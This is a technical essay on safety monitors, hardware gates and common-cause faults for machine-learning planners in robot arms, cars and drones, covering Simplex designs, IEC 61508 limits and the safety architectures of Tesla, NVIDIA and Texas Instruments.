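A planner with access to the bus can also flood it with high-priority messages that delay a stop command, which is another reason to let permission expire. The designer has to look for less obvious routes to the motors, such as a line that releases the brakes or a message that changes a drive's speed limit.

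The second design puts a gate on its own microcontroller, between the planner's computer and the car's control bus. The gate starts in a silent mode, in which it sends nothing. The planner's computer then signals which car model the gate is in, and the gate applies that model's limits on steering and braking. The gate also has a developer mode that passes every message, but the release firmware disables it.

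Every command in this design passes through the gate, but the planner's computer chooses the gate's limits by selecting the car model. If a bug selects the wrong car model, the gate may pass a steering command that is too abrupt for the car. The silent start and the disabled test mode make the design safer, but they don't prevent this mistake. The factory could store the car model in the gate and lock that setting. The gate should also reject firmware without the manufacturer's digital signature, because otherwise the planner's computer could install a version that passes every command.

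### Synergistic Simplex

The verified monitor in a Simplex design is normally not allowed to use machine-learning outputs, because a fault in the learned model could then cause errors in the monitor that supervises it. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan et al., 2026) sets out conditions for relaxing this rule.

Their design extends an earlier one by Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*. The earlier design pairs a car's learned obstacle detector with a simple geometric one, which looks for abrupt changes in slope between neighbouring lidar points. If the geometric detector finds an obstacle in the car's way that the learned one missed, the car brakes. The researchers worked out how tall an obstacle has to be for the geometric detector to find it at a given distance. From this they derived a speed below which the car always stops before hitting a stationary obstacle:

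*v* = √((*aL*)² + 2*aD*) − *aL*

Here *a* is the braking deceleration, *L* is the longest computing delay, and *D* is the distance available for stopping, after a safety margin. With a deceleration of 7.5 metres per second squared, a delay of 10 milliseconds and a margin of 0.1 metres, the simulated car could drive at up to 17.71 metres per second. At that speed, if the delay were 100 milliseconds instead of 10, the car would travel another 1.6 metres before braking, far more than the margin. The proof assumes that communication is lossless and data are always fresh, so it relies on protections such as counters and age limits.

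The geometric detector has no information about lanes, so the car may brake for an obstacle beside its path. Synergistic Simplex gives the monitor the lane boundaries from the learned model. The car then brakes for an obstacle in its own lane, releases the throttle for one in a neighbouring lane and ignores those further away.

Bansal and colleagues decide which learned outputs the monitor may use by drawing the software as a graph, with an arrow from one function to another if a fault in the first can spread to the second. The graph must have no loops, and all paths must end at one function, such as the planner that commands the car. The monitor may use an output only if no path runs, in either direction, between the function that produces it and the learned obstacle detector. This rules out data that the detector depends on, because a single fault could then mislead both the detector and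 its monitor. The proof also excludes outputs that depend on the detector, because using them would create a loop.

The proof compares the probability of a system failure under different faults. A lane fault causes a system failure with probability *f*<sub>1</sub>, and an obstacle-detection fault causes one with probability *f*<sub>2</sub> if no monitor stops it. A lane fault misleads the monitor with probability *f*<sub>3</sub>.

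| What is faulty | Learned model alone | Perception Simplex | Synergistic Simplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle detection only | *f*<sub>2</sub> | 0 | 0 |
| Lane detection only | *f*<sub>1</sub> | *f*<sub>1</sub> | *f*<sub>1</sub> |
| Both | *f*<sub>1</sub> + *f*<sub>2</sub> − *f*<sub>1</sub>*f*<sub>2</sub> | *f*<sub>1</sub> | *f*<sub>1</sub> + *f*<sub>2</sub>*f*<sub>3</sub> − *f*<sub>1</sub>*f*<sub>2</sub>*f*<sub>3</sub> |

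Perception Simplex guarantees safety only when obstacle detection is the sole fault. Synergistic Simplex keeps this guarantee because the lanes are correct in that case and can't cause the monitor to make an error. It adds risk when obstacle detection and lane detection both fail. If *f*<sub>1</sub> is 0.1 and the other two probabilities are each 0.5, the probability of failure is 0.1 with Perception Simplex, 0.325 with Synergistic Simplex and 0.55 with no monitor.

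Bansal and colleagues accept this risk because a car with faulty lane detection is already unsafe. This is reasonable if the two functions rarely fail together, but the graph condition doesn't ensure that, because it allows both to depend on a third. Bansal and colleagues' test system takes its lanes and its obstacle detections from the same neural network, TransFuser++. In this type of network, an encoder turns sensor data into a grid of features, which other parts of the network use to predict outputs such as road markings (Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger, 2023, *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*). A fault in an encoder that serves both functions could hide a parked car and shift the lane boundary at the same time.

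When the planner proposes an unsafe action, the design also lets the monitor send back the violated constraint and request another action. The monitor verifies the new action too, and uses its own safe action if the new one also fails. The proof for this step sets no time limit on the planner's response. On a real machine, the gate should keep blocking the unsafe action while it waits, and a car may have to start braking before the response arrives.

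Bansal and colleagues ran their main experiments in CARLA, a driving simulator, with ten runs per system in each of two scenarios. To imitate a missed obstacle, they recorded the learned model's commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the learned model alone crashed in every run, while the two monitored versions, Perception Simplex and Synergistic Simplex, always stopped in time. When the obstacle was in a neighbouring lane, no system crashed, but the learned model finished all ten routes, Synergistic Simplex seven and Perception Simplex one. In a separate test in the nuPlan simulator, the link back to the planner let the car get past an obstacle in its lane in 29 of 39 runs.

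The lane information clearly reduced unnecessary stops. But the experiments assumed correct lane detection, so they didn't test the case in which Synergistic Simplex is riskier than its predecessor. The proof also covers only obstacles that stand still or move away, which excludes a person walking towards the arm.

The graph contains software functions but no processors, memory or clocks, and the proof assumes that all sensors deliver correct data on time. On a shared chip, the memory controller serves both the learned detector and the monitor. Adding that controller to the graph would introduce the kind of common source that the conditions forbid, unless separate evidence showed that its faults can't mislead the monitor. The proof therefore can't justify placing the detector and the monitor on one chip.

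### A separate sensor or the planner's perception

A check can have its own sensor, run its own detector on the planner's sensor data, or read the planner's list of detected objects.

| | Own simple sensor | Own detector, shared lidar | Planner's object list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Sensor, cable and input | Processor time and access to raw data | Very little |
| Coverage | Often a small area or a single plane | The lidar's field of view | Everything the planner recognizes |
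| False stops | Common, as it can't tell objects apart | Common without lane information | Fewer |
| Shared blind spots | Fewest, if the sensor type differs | Sensor faults and bad weather | Also everything the planner misses |

The object list is detailed and takes few resources to use. But the check is needed most when the planner doesn't recognize a person, and in that case the list omits the person and the check finds nothing in the arm's way. Even then, the list can have a correct checksum, the next counter value and a recent time stamp. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) inserted different perception errors into a simulated driving scenario. Missed objects and blind regions had the highest odds ratios, which measure how strongly an error is linked to an outcome.

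Several learned models can check each other. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a monitor that requires a majority of independent perception models to confirm each object within a zone around the vehicle. This helps less if the models make the same mistakes. Suppose each of three models misses one person in a thousand. If the misses are independent, at least two models miss the same person about 3 times in a million. If a tenth of each model's misses come from a cause that affects all three, such as glare, the rate rises to about 100 in a million.

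A separate detector on the shared lidar avoids the planner's recognition errors at little cost. The geometric detector in Perception Simplex can process 169,600 points in 40 milliseconds on one core of a Jetson Xavier, an older robot computer. In 16 clear-weather scenes recorded by Waymo's cars, it faced 7,565 obstacles that posed a collision risk. An automatic comparison flagged 163 as missed, but Bansal and colleagues inspected these by hand and concluded that the detector had found all 163. They attributed 153 of the flags to inaccurate labels and 10 to a vehicle that the detector had split into two. This is encouraging, but successive frames often show the same object, so the scenes provide far fewer than 7,565 independent tests.

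The safety path and the planner still share the lidar's blind spots. By the same researchers' rule of thumb, haze cuts a lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog cuts it to a hundredth, so a 75-metre range shrinks to 75 centimetres in dense fog. The detector also needs some visible ground in front of an obstacle, which ruled out anything within 6.7 metres of the roof lidar on Waymo's cars. The researchers suggest adding low-mounted lidars to cover this area.

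For the factory arm, giving the safety check its own small scanner is probably worth the cost, because an unnecessary stop does little harm. The check can also use the planner's object list, as long as the list can trigger a stop but never cancel one. If the planner then misses a person, the scanner still protects them, and if it reports someone who isn't there, the arm only stops unnecessarily. On a motorway, an unnecessary emergency stop can cause a crash, so a car's designer has a stronger reason to let learned outputs cancel a stop, but also needs much stronger evidence that those outputs are right.

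## Physical faults that can disable both at once

A single dip in the supply voltage can upset both the planner and the arm's safety check, even if the check has its own scanner, cores and memory. Firewalls and traffic limits don't help against this kind of common-cause failure, because the fault doesn't have to spread from one to the other.

Some shared faults stop the arm safely. If the power supply fails completely, the arm gets neither commands nor permission, so the gate cuts motor power and the arm stops. A fault is dangerous if it leaves the arm moving while the check keeps approving commands it should reject. A complete supply failure is also dangerous for a drone, which falls when its motors lose power.

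| Shared cause | How it can affect both sides | What a chip designer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Supply | A dip or surge upsets every circuit on it | Separate supplies, voltage monitors |
| Clock | It stops or runs at the wrong speed | A separate clock, clock monitors |
| Reset | A glitch on a common line restarts both | Separate reset lines |
| Temperature | Heat from the accelerator spreads through the silicon | Distance, temperature sensors |
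| Substrate | Stray currents flow through the silicon under both | Distance, guard rings that collect the currents |
| Package stress | Plastic and silicon expand differently, which shifts voltages or cracks the die | Different positions on the die |
| Manufacturing defect | The same flaw appears in both copies, or one flaw damages both | Production tests, different designs |
| Radiation | A particle flips a bit in a circuit that both use | Error-correcting codes |

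Hoovinalli's *‘Mind The Gap’ Between Redundant Hardware Elements for Functional Safety* describes many of these causes and remedies. For example, package stress is highest at the centre of the die and falls towards the edges, so two identical voltage references at different positions are unlikely to drift by the same amount. Comparing them can reveal the drift.

In unprotected memory, bit flips caused by radiation can be up to 1,000 times as frequent as permanent faults, according to Analog Devices' *Functional Safety for Integrated Circuits* (2018). Most flips change a single stored value and so affect only the permission path or only the planner, but a flip in the register that sets a shared clock affects both.

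People can also provoke hardware faults deliberately, so the security analysis of a machine has to consider them.

### Sudden load and heat

A learned planner puts an uneven load on the power supply. The GPU is almost idle while it waits for the next image, and then thousands of its arithmetic units start work within a few nanoseconds. The voltage regulator on the board needs longer than that to react. Until it does, the current has to come from nearby capacitors through wires that have some resistance *R* and inductance *L*, and the voltage at the transistors falls by roughly:

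voltage drop = *R* × Δ*I* + *L* × Δ*I* / Δ*t*

Here Δ*I* is the increase in current and Δ*t* is the time it takes. For example, if the chip's power jumps by 40 watts at 0.8 volts within 10 nanoseconds, the current rises by 50 amperes. With a resistance of 0.5 milliohms and an inductance of 10 picohenries, the voltage drops by 25 + 50 = 75 millivolts, or about 9 per cent.

Transistors switch more slowly at a lower voltage, so a signal can arrive after the clock edge that should have captured it. The circuit then stores the wrong value. Manufacturers leave a margin for this, and some chips briefly slow the clock when they detect a dip. A check on the same supply as the GPU depends on that margin every time the planner starts a pass. A separate supply, like the one NVIDIA gives the island on Thor, removes most of this coupling, although the two supplies still share a board input and a ground.

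Heat acts over seconds or minutes. When a die gets too hot, the chip lowers its clocks to produce less heat. This slows programs down, much as the language model slowed when Zhang and Ma lowered the GPU's clock on purpose. If lowering the clocks isn't enough, the chip switches off.

A lower clock speed alone delays the arm's check only slightly. If the check needs 2 million cycles, it takes 1 millisecond at 2 gigahertz and 4 milliseconds at 0.5 gigahertz, so the total response grows from 200 to 203 milliseconds. The designer only has to calculate *C* for the lowest clock speed the chip can switch to.

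The timer that limits each permission is more vulnerable. If it counts cycles of the same clock and heat slows that clock to a quarter of its speed, a permission meant to last 10 milliseconds lasts 40. If the check also hangs, the total response takes 239 milliseconds instead of 209, and a person can walk 382 millimetres in that time instead of 334. The overheating has then weakened both the check and the timer that protects against its failure. A timer with its own fixed clock avoids this.

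The size of both effects depends on the chip, the board and the cooling, so a robot builder has to measure them on the finished machine. A useful test is to run the real planner at the highest permitted air temperature until the chip stops warming up, then start and stop the planner abruptly while recording the island's voltage and clock. A planner update can change the load pattern, which makes the old measurements less relevant.

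### What identical cores can miss

If one event makes both lockstep cores produce the same wrong output, the comparator detects no mismatch. Adding a third core doesn't help, because all three outputs are wrong in the same way.

A single fault can most easily disable both the permission path and the planner through an input they share. EE Power's *On chip redundancy and the myth of independence* describes battery-monitoring chips that measure the same voltage through two channels. Both channels may compare the battery with one reference voltage inside the chip. If that reference drifts by 3 per cent, both readings are wrong by the same amount, so they still agree. Likewise, two lockstep cores that read the same corrupted stopping distance will produce the same wrong decision.

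A fault inside the cores has to meet stricter conditions to escape detection. **On the Risk of Fault Coupling over the Chip Substrate** analyses how a disturbance could travel through the silicon and reach two copies of a processor on one die. Its experiments suggest that the effects on the two copies must closely coincide, hitting corresponding circuits at corresponding moments. Designers can make that coincidence less likely in three ways.

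- Staggered execution runs the second core a few cycles behind the first and delays the first core's outputs by the same number of cycles before the comparison. If the second core is 2 cycles behind, a very short dip hits one core at its 1,000th instruction and the other at its 998th, so the resulting errors will probably differ.
- Physical spacing keeps a local defect, hot spot or particle strike from reaching both cores. It works best if wires of one core don't cross the other.
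- Design diversity uses two different circuits or programs for the same task. They are less likely to respond to a disturbance with the same error, and a mistake in one design need not be in the other.

*Self-checking and fail-safe LSIs by intra-chip redundancy* (Kanekawa, Nohmi and colleagues, 1996) describes using spacing and staggering, which it calls diversity in space and time, to reduce matching faults between duplicate blocks on one chip. The comparators also checked themselves, because the second block provides no protection if the comparator always reports a match.

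These measures have limits. A delay of 2 cycles is 2 nanoseconds at one billion cycles per second, so if the voltage stays too low for a millisecond, both cores run the same instructions under the same bad conditions. Spacing doesn't help against a fault in a supply or clock that feeds both cores. Diversity covers the most causes but takes the most design work. Hoovinalli observes that designers like to reuse one circuit because the copies match electrically and the design takes less time. Two different circuits can also give slightly different correct answers, so the designer has to choose a tolerance instead of requiring an exact match.

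### The 25 per cent ceiling

In the current edition of IEC 61508, Part 2 (IEC, 2010), Annex E sets binding rules for chips that contain two channels. It uses a factor called β<sub>IC</sub>, the share of failures that are common to both channels. Separate tables list the design measures that raise this factor and those that lower it, and the resulting value must not exceed 0.25.

Failure rates on this scale are usually given in FIT, where 1 FIT is one failure per billion hours of operation. If λ is the failure rate of a channel, and the comparator catches every failure that affects only one of them, the rate that remains is:

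common-cause failure rate = β<sub>IC</sub> × λ

With λ = 400 FIT and the highest permitted factor, 0.25, this gives 0.25 × 400 = 100 FIT. That is 100 failures in a billion hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is the upper limit on dangerous failures for SIL 3.

Kanekawa (2013), in *Potential of Fault-Detection Coverage by means of On-Chip Redundancy*, argues that a fixed ceiling on the fraction of common failures makes little sense because the dangerous rate also depends on the channel's failure rate, λ. If λ is 200 FIT, half of the failures could be common and the dangerous rate would still be only 100 FIT, but at 1,000 FIT, a factor of 0.25 gives 250 FIT, which is too high.

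Kanekawa also takes into account that a chip can detect some common-cause failures. If it detects a fraction *c* of them in time to reach the safe state, the dangerous rate becomes:

dangerous rate = β<sub>IC</sub> × λ × (1 − *c*)

At 400 FIT and a factor of 0.25, detecting 90 per cent leaves 10 FIT, the upper limit for SIL 4. He proposes redundant codes to achieve this coverage. These add bits to each value so that most corrupted values are invalid, and an error can be detected even if it occurs in both channels.

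His arithmetic is correct, but λ, β<sub>IC</sub> and *c* are all estimates, and an error in any of them changes the result in proportion. A fixed ceiling guards against an underestimated λ, because a manufacturer can't use a low failure rate to justify a chip whose channels share almost everything.

The 100 FIT is also the limit for the whole safety function. Analog Devices points out that the sensor, logic and actuator have to share it, which can leave a single chip with less than 10 FIT. If the arm's chip is allotted 10 FIT and each channel fails at 400 FIT, β<sub>IC</sub> can be at most 0.025 without further detection. That is a tenth of the annex's ceiling, so a chip that just meets the ceiling may be far from good enough for the machine.

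The ceiling is higher than the common-cause shares of 1, 5 or 10 per cent in the standard's tables for separate hardware. But one chip usually fails less often than two. In an example from Analog Devices, two chips with 500,000 transistors each have a combined failure rate of 140 FIT (70 per chip), while one chip with a million transistors has a rate of 80 FIT.

Those figures can illustrate the trade-off for two redundant channels. On one die, each channel accounts for 40 FIT, and a quarter of that, 10 FIT, is common failures. On two chips, common failures are 1 to 10 per cent of 70 FIT, or 0.7 to 7 FIT. The two chips break down more often, but fewer of their failures disable both channels, so they are usually the better choice for a machine that can stop safely.

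### How high can one chip go?

The Analog Devices author doubts that anyone can claim more than SIL 3 for a single chip, but notes that some tables in the standard include SIL 4. Cai, Jin and colleagues (2014), in *Analysis on the application of on-chip redundancy in the safety-critical system*, observe that the standard limits on-chip redundancy to SIL 3 without explaining why. They analysed redundant channels on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can configure, and also concluded that SIL 3 is the maximum. Of these sources, only Kanekawa departs from the SIL 3 limit.

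The dispute matters little for the factory arm. According to Analog Devices, machinery doesn't use SIL 4, which is for industries such as rail and nuclear power, where one failure can hurt hundreds of people. A robot builder has more reason to ask whether a large SoC can support even a SIL 3 claim when the planner takes up most of its area.

The rules are also about to change. Voting on the third edition of IEC 61508-2 is due to close on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026). The new edition moves the material in the old Annex E to a separate part, IEC 61508-2-1, and a new Annex E sets requirements for common-cause failures in general. exida, which certifies safety products, reports that the semiconductor part has over 100 pages, compared with about 27 scattered through the 2010 edition, and contains a new way to analyse on-chip redundancy. exida expects publication in late 2026 or early 2027.

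The delay has worried people who work on the standard. BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems Part 2-1* earlier proposed issuing the semiconductor rules as an interim document because new developments might make the standard out of date before 2027. A team that starts designing a chip or robot now should plan for the new part of the standard, because an argument that rests only on the 0.25 ceiling may soon be outdated.

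### An island beside a larger accelerator

According to Analog Devices, Annex E appears to address microcontrollers with two identical cores in lockstep. It offers no guidance for digital channels with different designs, or for independence between a circuit and the on-chip diagnostics that monitor it. A safety island beside a GPU involves both cases. The annex does suit the identical lockstep cores inside the island.

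β<sub>IC</sub> is confusing to apply to the island and the GPU because their failure rates differ so much. If the GPU fails at 2,000 FIT, the island fails at 50 FIT, and shared causes disable both at 20 FIT, the same joint failures make up 1 per cent of the GPU's failures, which looks excellent, but 40 per cent of the island's, which is well over the ceiling.

The formula also assumes that the machine is safe as long as one channel works. A planner isn't a second safety channel, because it can propose a dangerous movement even when its hardware is working correctly. The arm therefore needs the check all the time, and any failure that leaves the check approving bad movements is dangerous, whether or not the GPU fails too.

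A better figure for the arm is therefore the total rate, in FIT, of faults that keep the gate open when it should close. This total includes faults that start in the GPU's circuits and reach the island, as well as faults in the island alone. It excludes faults that only stop the check, provided that permission expires and the timer still works. For a drone, the total must also include any fault that stops the fallback controller.

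To calculate that rate, the builder needs failure data for the island and everything it depends on, and an analysis of how GPU faults could reach the island. Part of this work is known in safety standards as dependent-failure analysis. Only the chip's manufacturer knows the layout, supply network and routing well enough to do that analysis.

### Kopetz's case against one die

Kopetz (2004), in *The Fault Hypothesis for the Time-Triggered Architecture*, argues that one die cannot contain two independent regions for physical faults. He works on computers for aircraft and cars that steer or brake electronically with no mechanical backup. By his definition, if a single fault can affect a shared resource, everything that uses that resource belongs to the same fault containment region.

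According to Kopetz, the parts of an SoC share physical space, the production process and its masks, the bulk silicon, the power supply and ground, and the timing source. He acknowledges that designers can separate some of these, but not all. He concludes that designers of a safety-critical system have to treat the whole SoC as one unit that can fail in any way, and cannot assume that an error detector on the same die is independent.

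Failing "in any way" includes sending a signal that receivers interpret differently, as well as going silent or sending an obviously wrong command. In one of his examples, a faulty node sends a brake command whose voltage or timing is slightly outside the specification. Only the left brakes accept it, so the car swerves. A weak power supply could similarly affect the arm's permission signal, which one receiver might read as "on" and another as "off".

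Kopetz supports his demand for independence with experiments on guardians, devices that let a computer send messages only in its assigned time slots. Researchers injected faults and compared how often a faulty computer fell silent with how often it sent a message at the wrong time.

| Protection | Silent failures for each failure that produced a mistimed message |
|---|---|
| None | about 50 |
| Local guardian at the computer | about 1,000 |
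| Separate central guardian | no mistimed messages so far |

These results support using a separate guardian, but they come from different projects and cover only message timing. They don't show how often a well-designed island would fail together with a GPU.

Kopetz accepts running critical and less critical software on one chip. His architecture includes a computer that hosts both in separate partitions, with a small, verified unit between them. The partitions keep software faults from spreading, but the architecture relies on other chips to keep working when a physical fault makes this one fail. El Salloum (2007), a thesis from the same university in Vienna, makes the same distinction. Three copies of a function on one SoC make its service more reliable, but systems with the highest demands need the copies on different SoCs.

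### The reply from chip designers

Chip makers now use remedies for several items on Kopetz's list. An island can have its own supply, clock and reset. Distance and guard rings weaken the coupling through silicon, and monitors can report when a supply or clock leaves its permitted range. Both sides still share the masks, the bulk silicon and the package.

Diagnostics on the die also have advantages. Analog Devices argues that a chip designer can tailor them to the ways each block is likely to fail and run them very often. They usually work differently from the block they monitor, so the same fault is unlikely to disable both in the same way. When a shared cause does disable both, it is often electrical interference, a bad power supply or excessive heat, and a monitor in another package might also be affected.

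That last point is fair for a surge that enters the board from outside. It is weaker for faults that begin inside the SoC, such as a latch-up, in which a parasitic path through the silicon conducts a large current until the chip loses power. A second chip with its own regulator can survive a latch-up in the SoC and cut power to the motors.

On-die error logs can also warn that a chip is starting to fail. Kopetz estimates that more than half of brief failures may come from physical defects that appear intermittently before they become permanent. If an SoC logs every corrected bit and every restart, the operator can replace the chip when the count rises. This reduces the number of failures but can't prevent a sudden one.

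Much of the disagreement comes from different targets for the failure rate. Kopetz wants a whole system to fail at most once in a billion hours, a rate of 1 FIT, although a single component may fail at 1,000 FIT. If only the common failures of two 400-FIT channels mattered, β<sub>IC</sub> would have to be 0.0025 or less, and evidence for such a low value on one die is hard to imagine. For SIL 3, the same calculation gives a limit of 0.25. An on-die check can therefore be reasonable for a machine with a modest target but unacceptable for a fly-by-wire aircraft.

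His view is still the better starting point for the planner's chip. Anyone who claims that a particular shared cause can't disable the check should have to prove it, because the die has common parts that are only assumed to be harmless. The reason for caution, according to *Safety Critical Systems Can't Have Single Points of Failure* (2014), is that a fault anywhere in a containment region makes the whole region unreliable, including the parts that still seem to work.

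Placing the island and the GPU on separate dies in one package limits the damage from a defect in either die, but they still share the package, much of the heat and usually the board's power supply.

### What an external monitor catches

A small chip beside the SoC can monitor for the faults that the SoC is least able to detect in itself. IEC 61508 requires power-supply monitoring, for which designers normally use a supervisory chip, as *Safe by Design* in *Power Systems Design* explains. Such chips often include a watchdog timer. Analog Devices calls supply monitors and watchdogs the diagnostics of last resort. IEC 61508 doesn't say that they must be separate from the SoC, but some independent assessors insist on it.

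| External part | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage monitor | A supply that is too high or too low at the board | Very short dips inside the die, wrong results at a normal voltage |
| Watchdog timer with a time window | A check that has stopped or runs much too slowly or too fast | A wrong decision that arrives on time |
| Microcontroller | Wrong answers to test questions, and decisions that contradict its own sensors | Errors in sensor data that reach it only through the SoC |

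The voltage monitor measures at the board, where capacitors smooth out a dip that lasts only a few nanoseconds at the transistors. A monitor on the die can catch such a dip, but its reference voltage may drift with the rest of the chip. Using both monitors covers more faults than using either alone.

A watchdog's time window determines which clock faults it detects. Suppose the check normally signals every 10 milliseconds and the window runs from 8 to 12 milliseconds after the last signal. A clock running at half speed delays the next signal to 20 milliseconds, so the watchdog reacts at 12. A clock running 30 per cent fast triggers the watchdog too, because the signal arrives at 7.7 milliseconds, before the window opens. A clock running 10 per cent slow goes undetected because the signal arrives at 11.1 milliseconds, so the response bound has to allow for that error.

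A microcontroller can also test whether the check still decides correctly. It periodically sends the check a made-up reading with a person 0.5 metres away, which the check should refuse. If a fault has changed the stored stopping distance from 1.2 metres to 0.2, the check approves, and the microcontroller cuts the motor power. As with any self-test, the interval between tests uses up part of the process safety time. The gate must also be unable to accept a test answer as a real permission.

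To work when the SoC fails, the microcontroller needs its own clock and regulator, and a direct line to the gate that the SoC can't override. Several makers of robot and vehicle computers add such a chip. If the microcontroller can only send the SoC a request to stop, a dead SoC can't act on it.

The two chips still share a board. A surge on the input can destroy both if it gets past the protection circuits. A failed fan heats both, moisture can short-circuit both, and strong radio interference can disturb signals in both. Separate regulators, surge protection and a microcontroller rated for higher temperatures than the SoC reduce these risks. A gate that needs an active signal to stay open also helps, because the arm then stops if both chips fail.

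On a drone, the external chip has to be able to land the aircraft as well as cut power. To do that, it needs its own motion sensors, a landing program, and a power supply that still works after the SoC's has failed. If both chips share one regulator, a fault in it leaves nothing to fly the drone.

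## Where Tesla, NVIDIA and Texas Instruments place the final check

Tesla, NVIDIA and Texas Instruments all put safety processors on the same die as an AI accelerator, but each also keeps additional hardware outside the die. Tesla's 2019 car computer has a second complete SoC. NVIDIA adds an external safety microcontroller. Texas Instruments moved the safety microcontroller into the SoC but keeps a power chip with a watchdog outside.

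### Tesla: two chips that have to agree

Tesla began shipping its Full Self-Driving computer in 2019. The board carries two identical SoCs, each with its own processor cores, GPU and pair of neural-network accelerators. According to WikiChip's *FSD Chip*, which draws on Tesla's talks and correspondence, both chips receive data from all the sensors, and each makes its own plan for the car. A safety system compares the plans, and the car acts on them only if they agree.

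WikiChip describes this safety system as part of the chip. The system includes two cores in lockstep, which have final control over the actuators. They determine whether the two plans match and whether it is safe to act.

The slides that Tesla's Bannon, Venkataramanan and colleagues presented at Hot Chips, a conference for chip designers, show a block for safety and security on the die but don't mention lockstep. Cutress (2019), in *Hot Chips 31 Live Blogs*, noted during the talk that one chip acts as the master and carries out the agreed action, while the other validates it. Both chips contain a lockstep pair, but neither account explains which pair takes precedence if their results differ.

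The two chips share little hardware. Each has its own power supply, main memory and flash storage, and runs its own copy of the operating system. Half of the cameras run on one supply and half on the other, but both chips receive every camera's video. If one supply fails, the other chip still receives video from half of the cameras. Bannon and colleagues arranged for the cameras' fields of view to overlap.

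This layout addresses much of Kopetz's objection to a single die. A latch-up could disable one chip's accelerators and lockstep cores together, but the other chip has its own silicon and power supply. The chips share a board, a cooling system and a design, so any design mistake is present in both.

Comparing the two chips' plans catches a hardware fault that changes one of them, but not a mistake in the learned model. If both chips run the same network on the same images and the network fails to recognize a pedestrian, both plans take the car towards the pedestrian and the comparison passes. A Simplex design avoids this by using a checker that is simpler than the planner and works differently. The lockstep cores also test whether it is safe to act. That test could serve as such a checker, but neither WikiChip nor the slides give the rule it applies.

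The comparison also has to wait for the slower chip to finish its plan, so the response bound must include the longest time that either planner can take, or a time limit after which the car does something else. A Simplex check can withdraw permission without waiting for a new plan.

When the two chips' plans differ, the computer can tell that there is a fault but not which chip has it. Someone at Hot Chips asked what happens then, and the speaker answered that the frame rate is high and that one dropped frame doesn't affect performance. That is reasonable for a brief fault. If the computer makes 30 plans per second and the car drives at 30 metres per second, the car travels 1 metre for each plan it skips. But a permanent fault in one chip could make every pair of plans differ, and the car would then need another way to find the working chip, such as a self-test.

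Bannon and colleagues' slides give no maximum response time or failure rate. They state that the chip meets AEC-Q100, a set of stress tests for car electronics, but those tests don't measure how well a chip detects its own faults.

On the 2019 chip, each accelerator has 32 megabytes of its own memory for intermediate results, which probably reduces timing interference. Bannon and colleagues list eliminating reads and writes to main memory as a design goal. They wanted to save power, but less accelerator traffic also means shorter waits for any core that needs main memory.

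### How Tesla has used the second chip since

Redundant hardware protects a car only if the software uses it. Teslarati, a news site about Tesla, reported in 2019 that the company had so far used only one of the two computers. A hacker known as greentheonly had found that update 19.40.50.1 started a full copy of the driving software on the second chip, which had previously run only an idle loop.

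In *HOT CHIPS*, McLellan (2019) reported from the same conference that Tesla designed the chips to run either redundantly or separately. Running them separately gives the planner up to twice the computing power but leaves the car without a second plan for comparison.

The next computer, Hardware 4 or AI4, also has two SoCs. The same hacker took one apart and found a mostly symmetrical board with identical power connections on each side. However, Electrek's *Tesla’s new self-driving (HW4) computer leaks* reports that he found removing power from one side also disables the network switch, which cuts the link to the car's entertainment system. That link may not matter for safety, but removing power from one side is a good test because a dependency like this is easy to miss on a diagram.

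Accounts conflict on how Tesla uses AI4. *Tesla AI4 brings two parallel brains to self-driving and Optimus*, on the fan site TeslaMagz, repeats Tesla's claim that AI4's two sides run the same tasks and check each other, and that either can take over. Electrek's *Tesla AI4 vs. NVIDIA Thor* says Tesla now needs both chips to run its software, which weakens the redundancy.

In November 2026, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said a new display of the car's surroundings uses half of one of the three accelerators on the second chip. UA.News' *Musk says Tesla will not install AI5 chip in cars* repeats Electrek's conclusion that Tesla divides its tasks between the chips. The display alone is weak evidence for this, since the computer could switch it off as soon as the second chip had to drive. Tesla has not publicly answered the important question of whether one chip can bring the car to a safe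 stop when the other fails.

Musk also said the model that generates the car's actions has 3 billion parameters. At one byte each, they take up 3 gigabytes, about 94 times the memory inside a 2019 accelerator. A model that size has to read most of its weights from main memory, so the delays on AI4 can't be estimated from the low memory traffic of the 2019 design.

According to Teslarati's *Tesla eyes AI5 chip as exclusive Optimus trait, not needed for self-driving*, Musk wrote that Tesla's cars will stay on AI4 and that the next chip, AI5, will go into the Optimus robot. For now, any capacity for a safe stop therefore has to come from the two chips that already run the planner and the display.

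### NVIDIA: an island that reports to another chip

NVIDIA sells its Orin and Thor SoCs in several product lines, including DRIVE for cars, IGX for industrial machines and Jetson for robots. Its safety island is best documented for the car version of Orin. NVIDIA's *Functional Safety Island (FSI)* lists its main parts:

- Four pairs of Cortex-R52 cores run in lockstep. Each pair has 512 kilobytes of private scratchpad memory as well as small caches.
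- All four pairs share another 3 megabytes inside the island.
- The island has its own supply rail and its own crystal, the part that sets the clock.
- Firewalls block access from the rest of the SoC.
- Two CAN controllers connect the island to a vehicle's control buses, and a separate serial link (SPI) connects it to an external microcontroller.

NVIDIA claims that the Orin island meets ASIL D for both its development process and random hardware faults. In principle, it could run the factory arm's whole permission check and send the result to the motor drives without using the main processor.

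The island's private memory limits how much sensor data it can hold at once. Three distances and a stopping distance fit easily, but 300,000 laser points with three 4-byte coordinates each take 3.6 million bytes, more than the 3 megabytes that the cores share. The island would have to process the scan in pieces or use its DMA engine to fetch it from main memory, where planner traffic can delay the transfer. NVIDIA gives no upper limit for that delay.

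The island also depends on the rest of the SoC at startup. It has no permanent storage, so the SoC's bootloader copies programs into the island's memory each time. A wrong stopping distance copied at that point would stay in use behind the firewalls. NVIDIA also warns that the island's software can start without its security keys, which NVIDIA permits only during development. A manufacturer has to make sure that no finished machine starts this way.

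While the machine runs, the island collects error reports. NVIDIA's *Error Reporting* describes the route on the car version of Thor:

1. Hardware monitors alert the island to a fault, or a program on the main processor reports one through a mailbox.
2. An error handler on the island decides whether the fault is critical.
3. For a critical fault, the island sends a report to the external microcontroller over the serial link and activates a separate error pin.
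4. The microcontroller responds.

NVIDIA supplies only a placeholder error handler, which treats some errors as critical for demonstration. The carmaker or its supplier has to write the real one. If they keep the placeholder, they have the hardware for a safety reaction, but no one has carefully decided which faults should trigger it.

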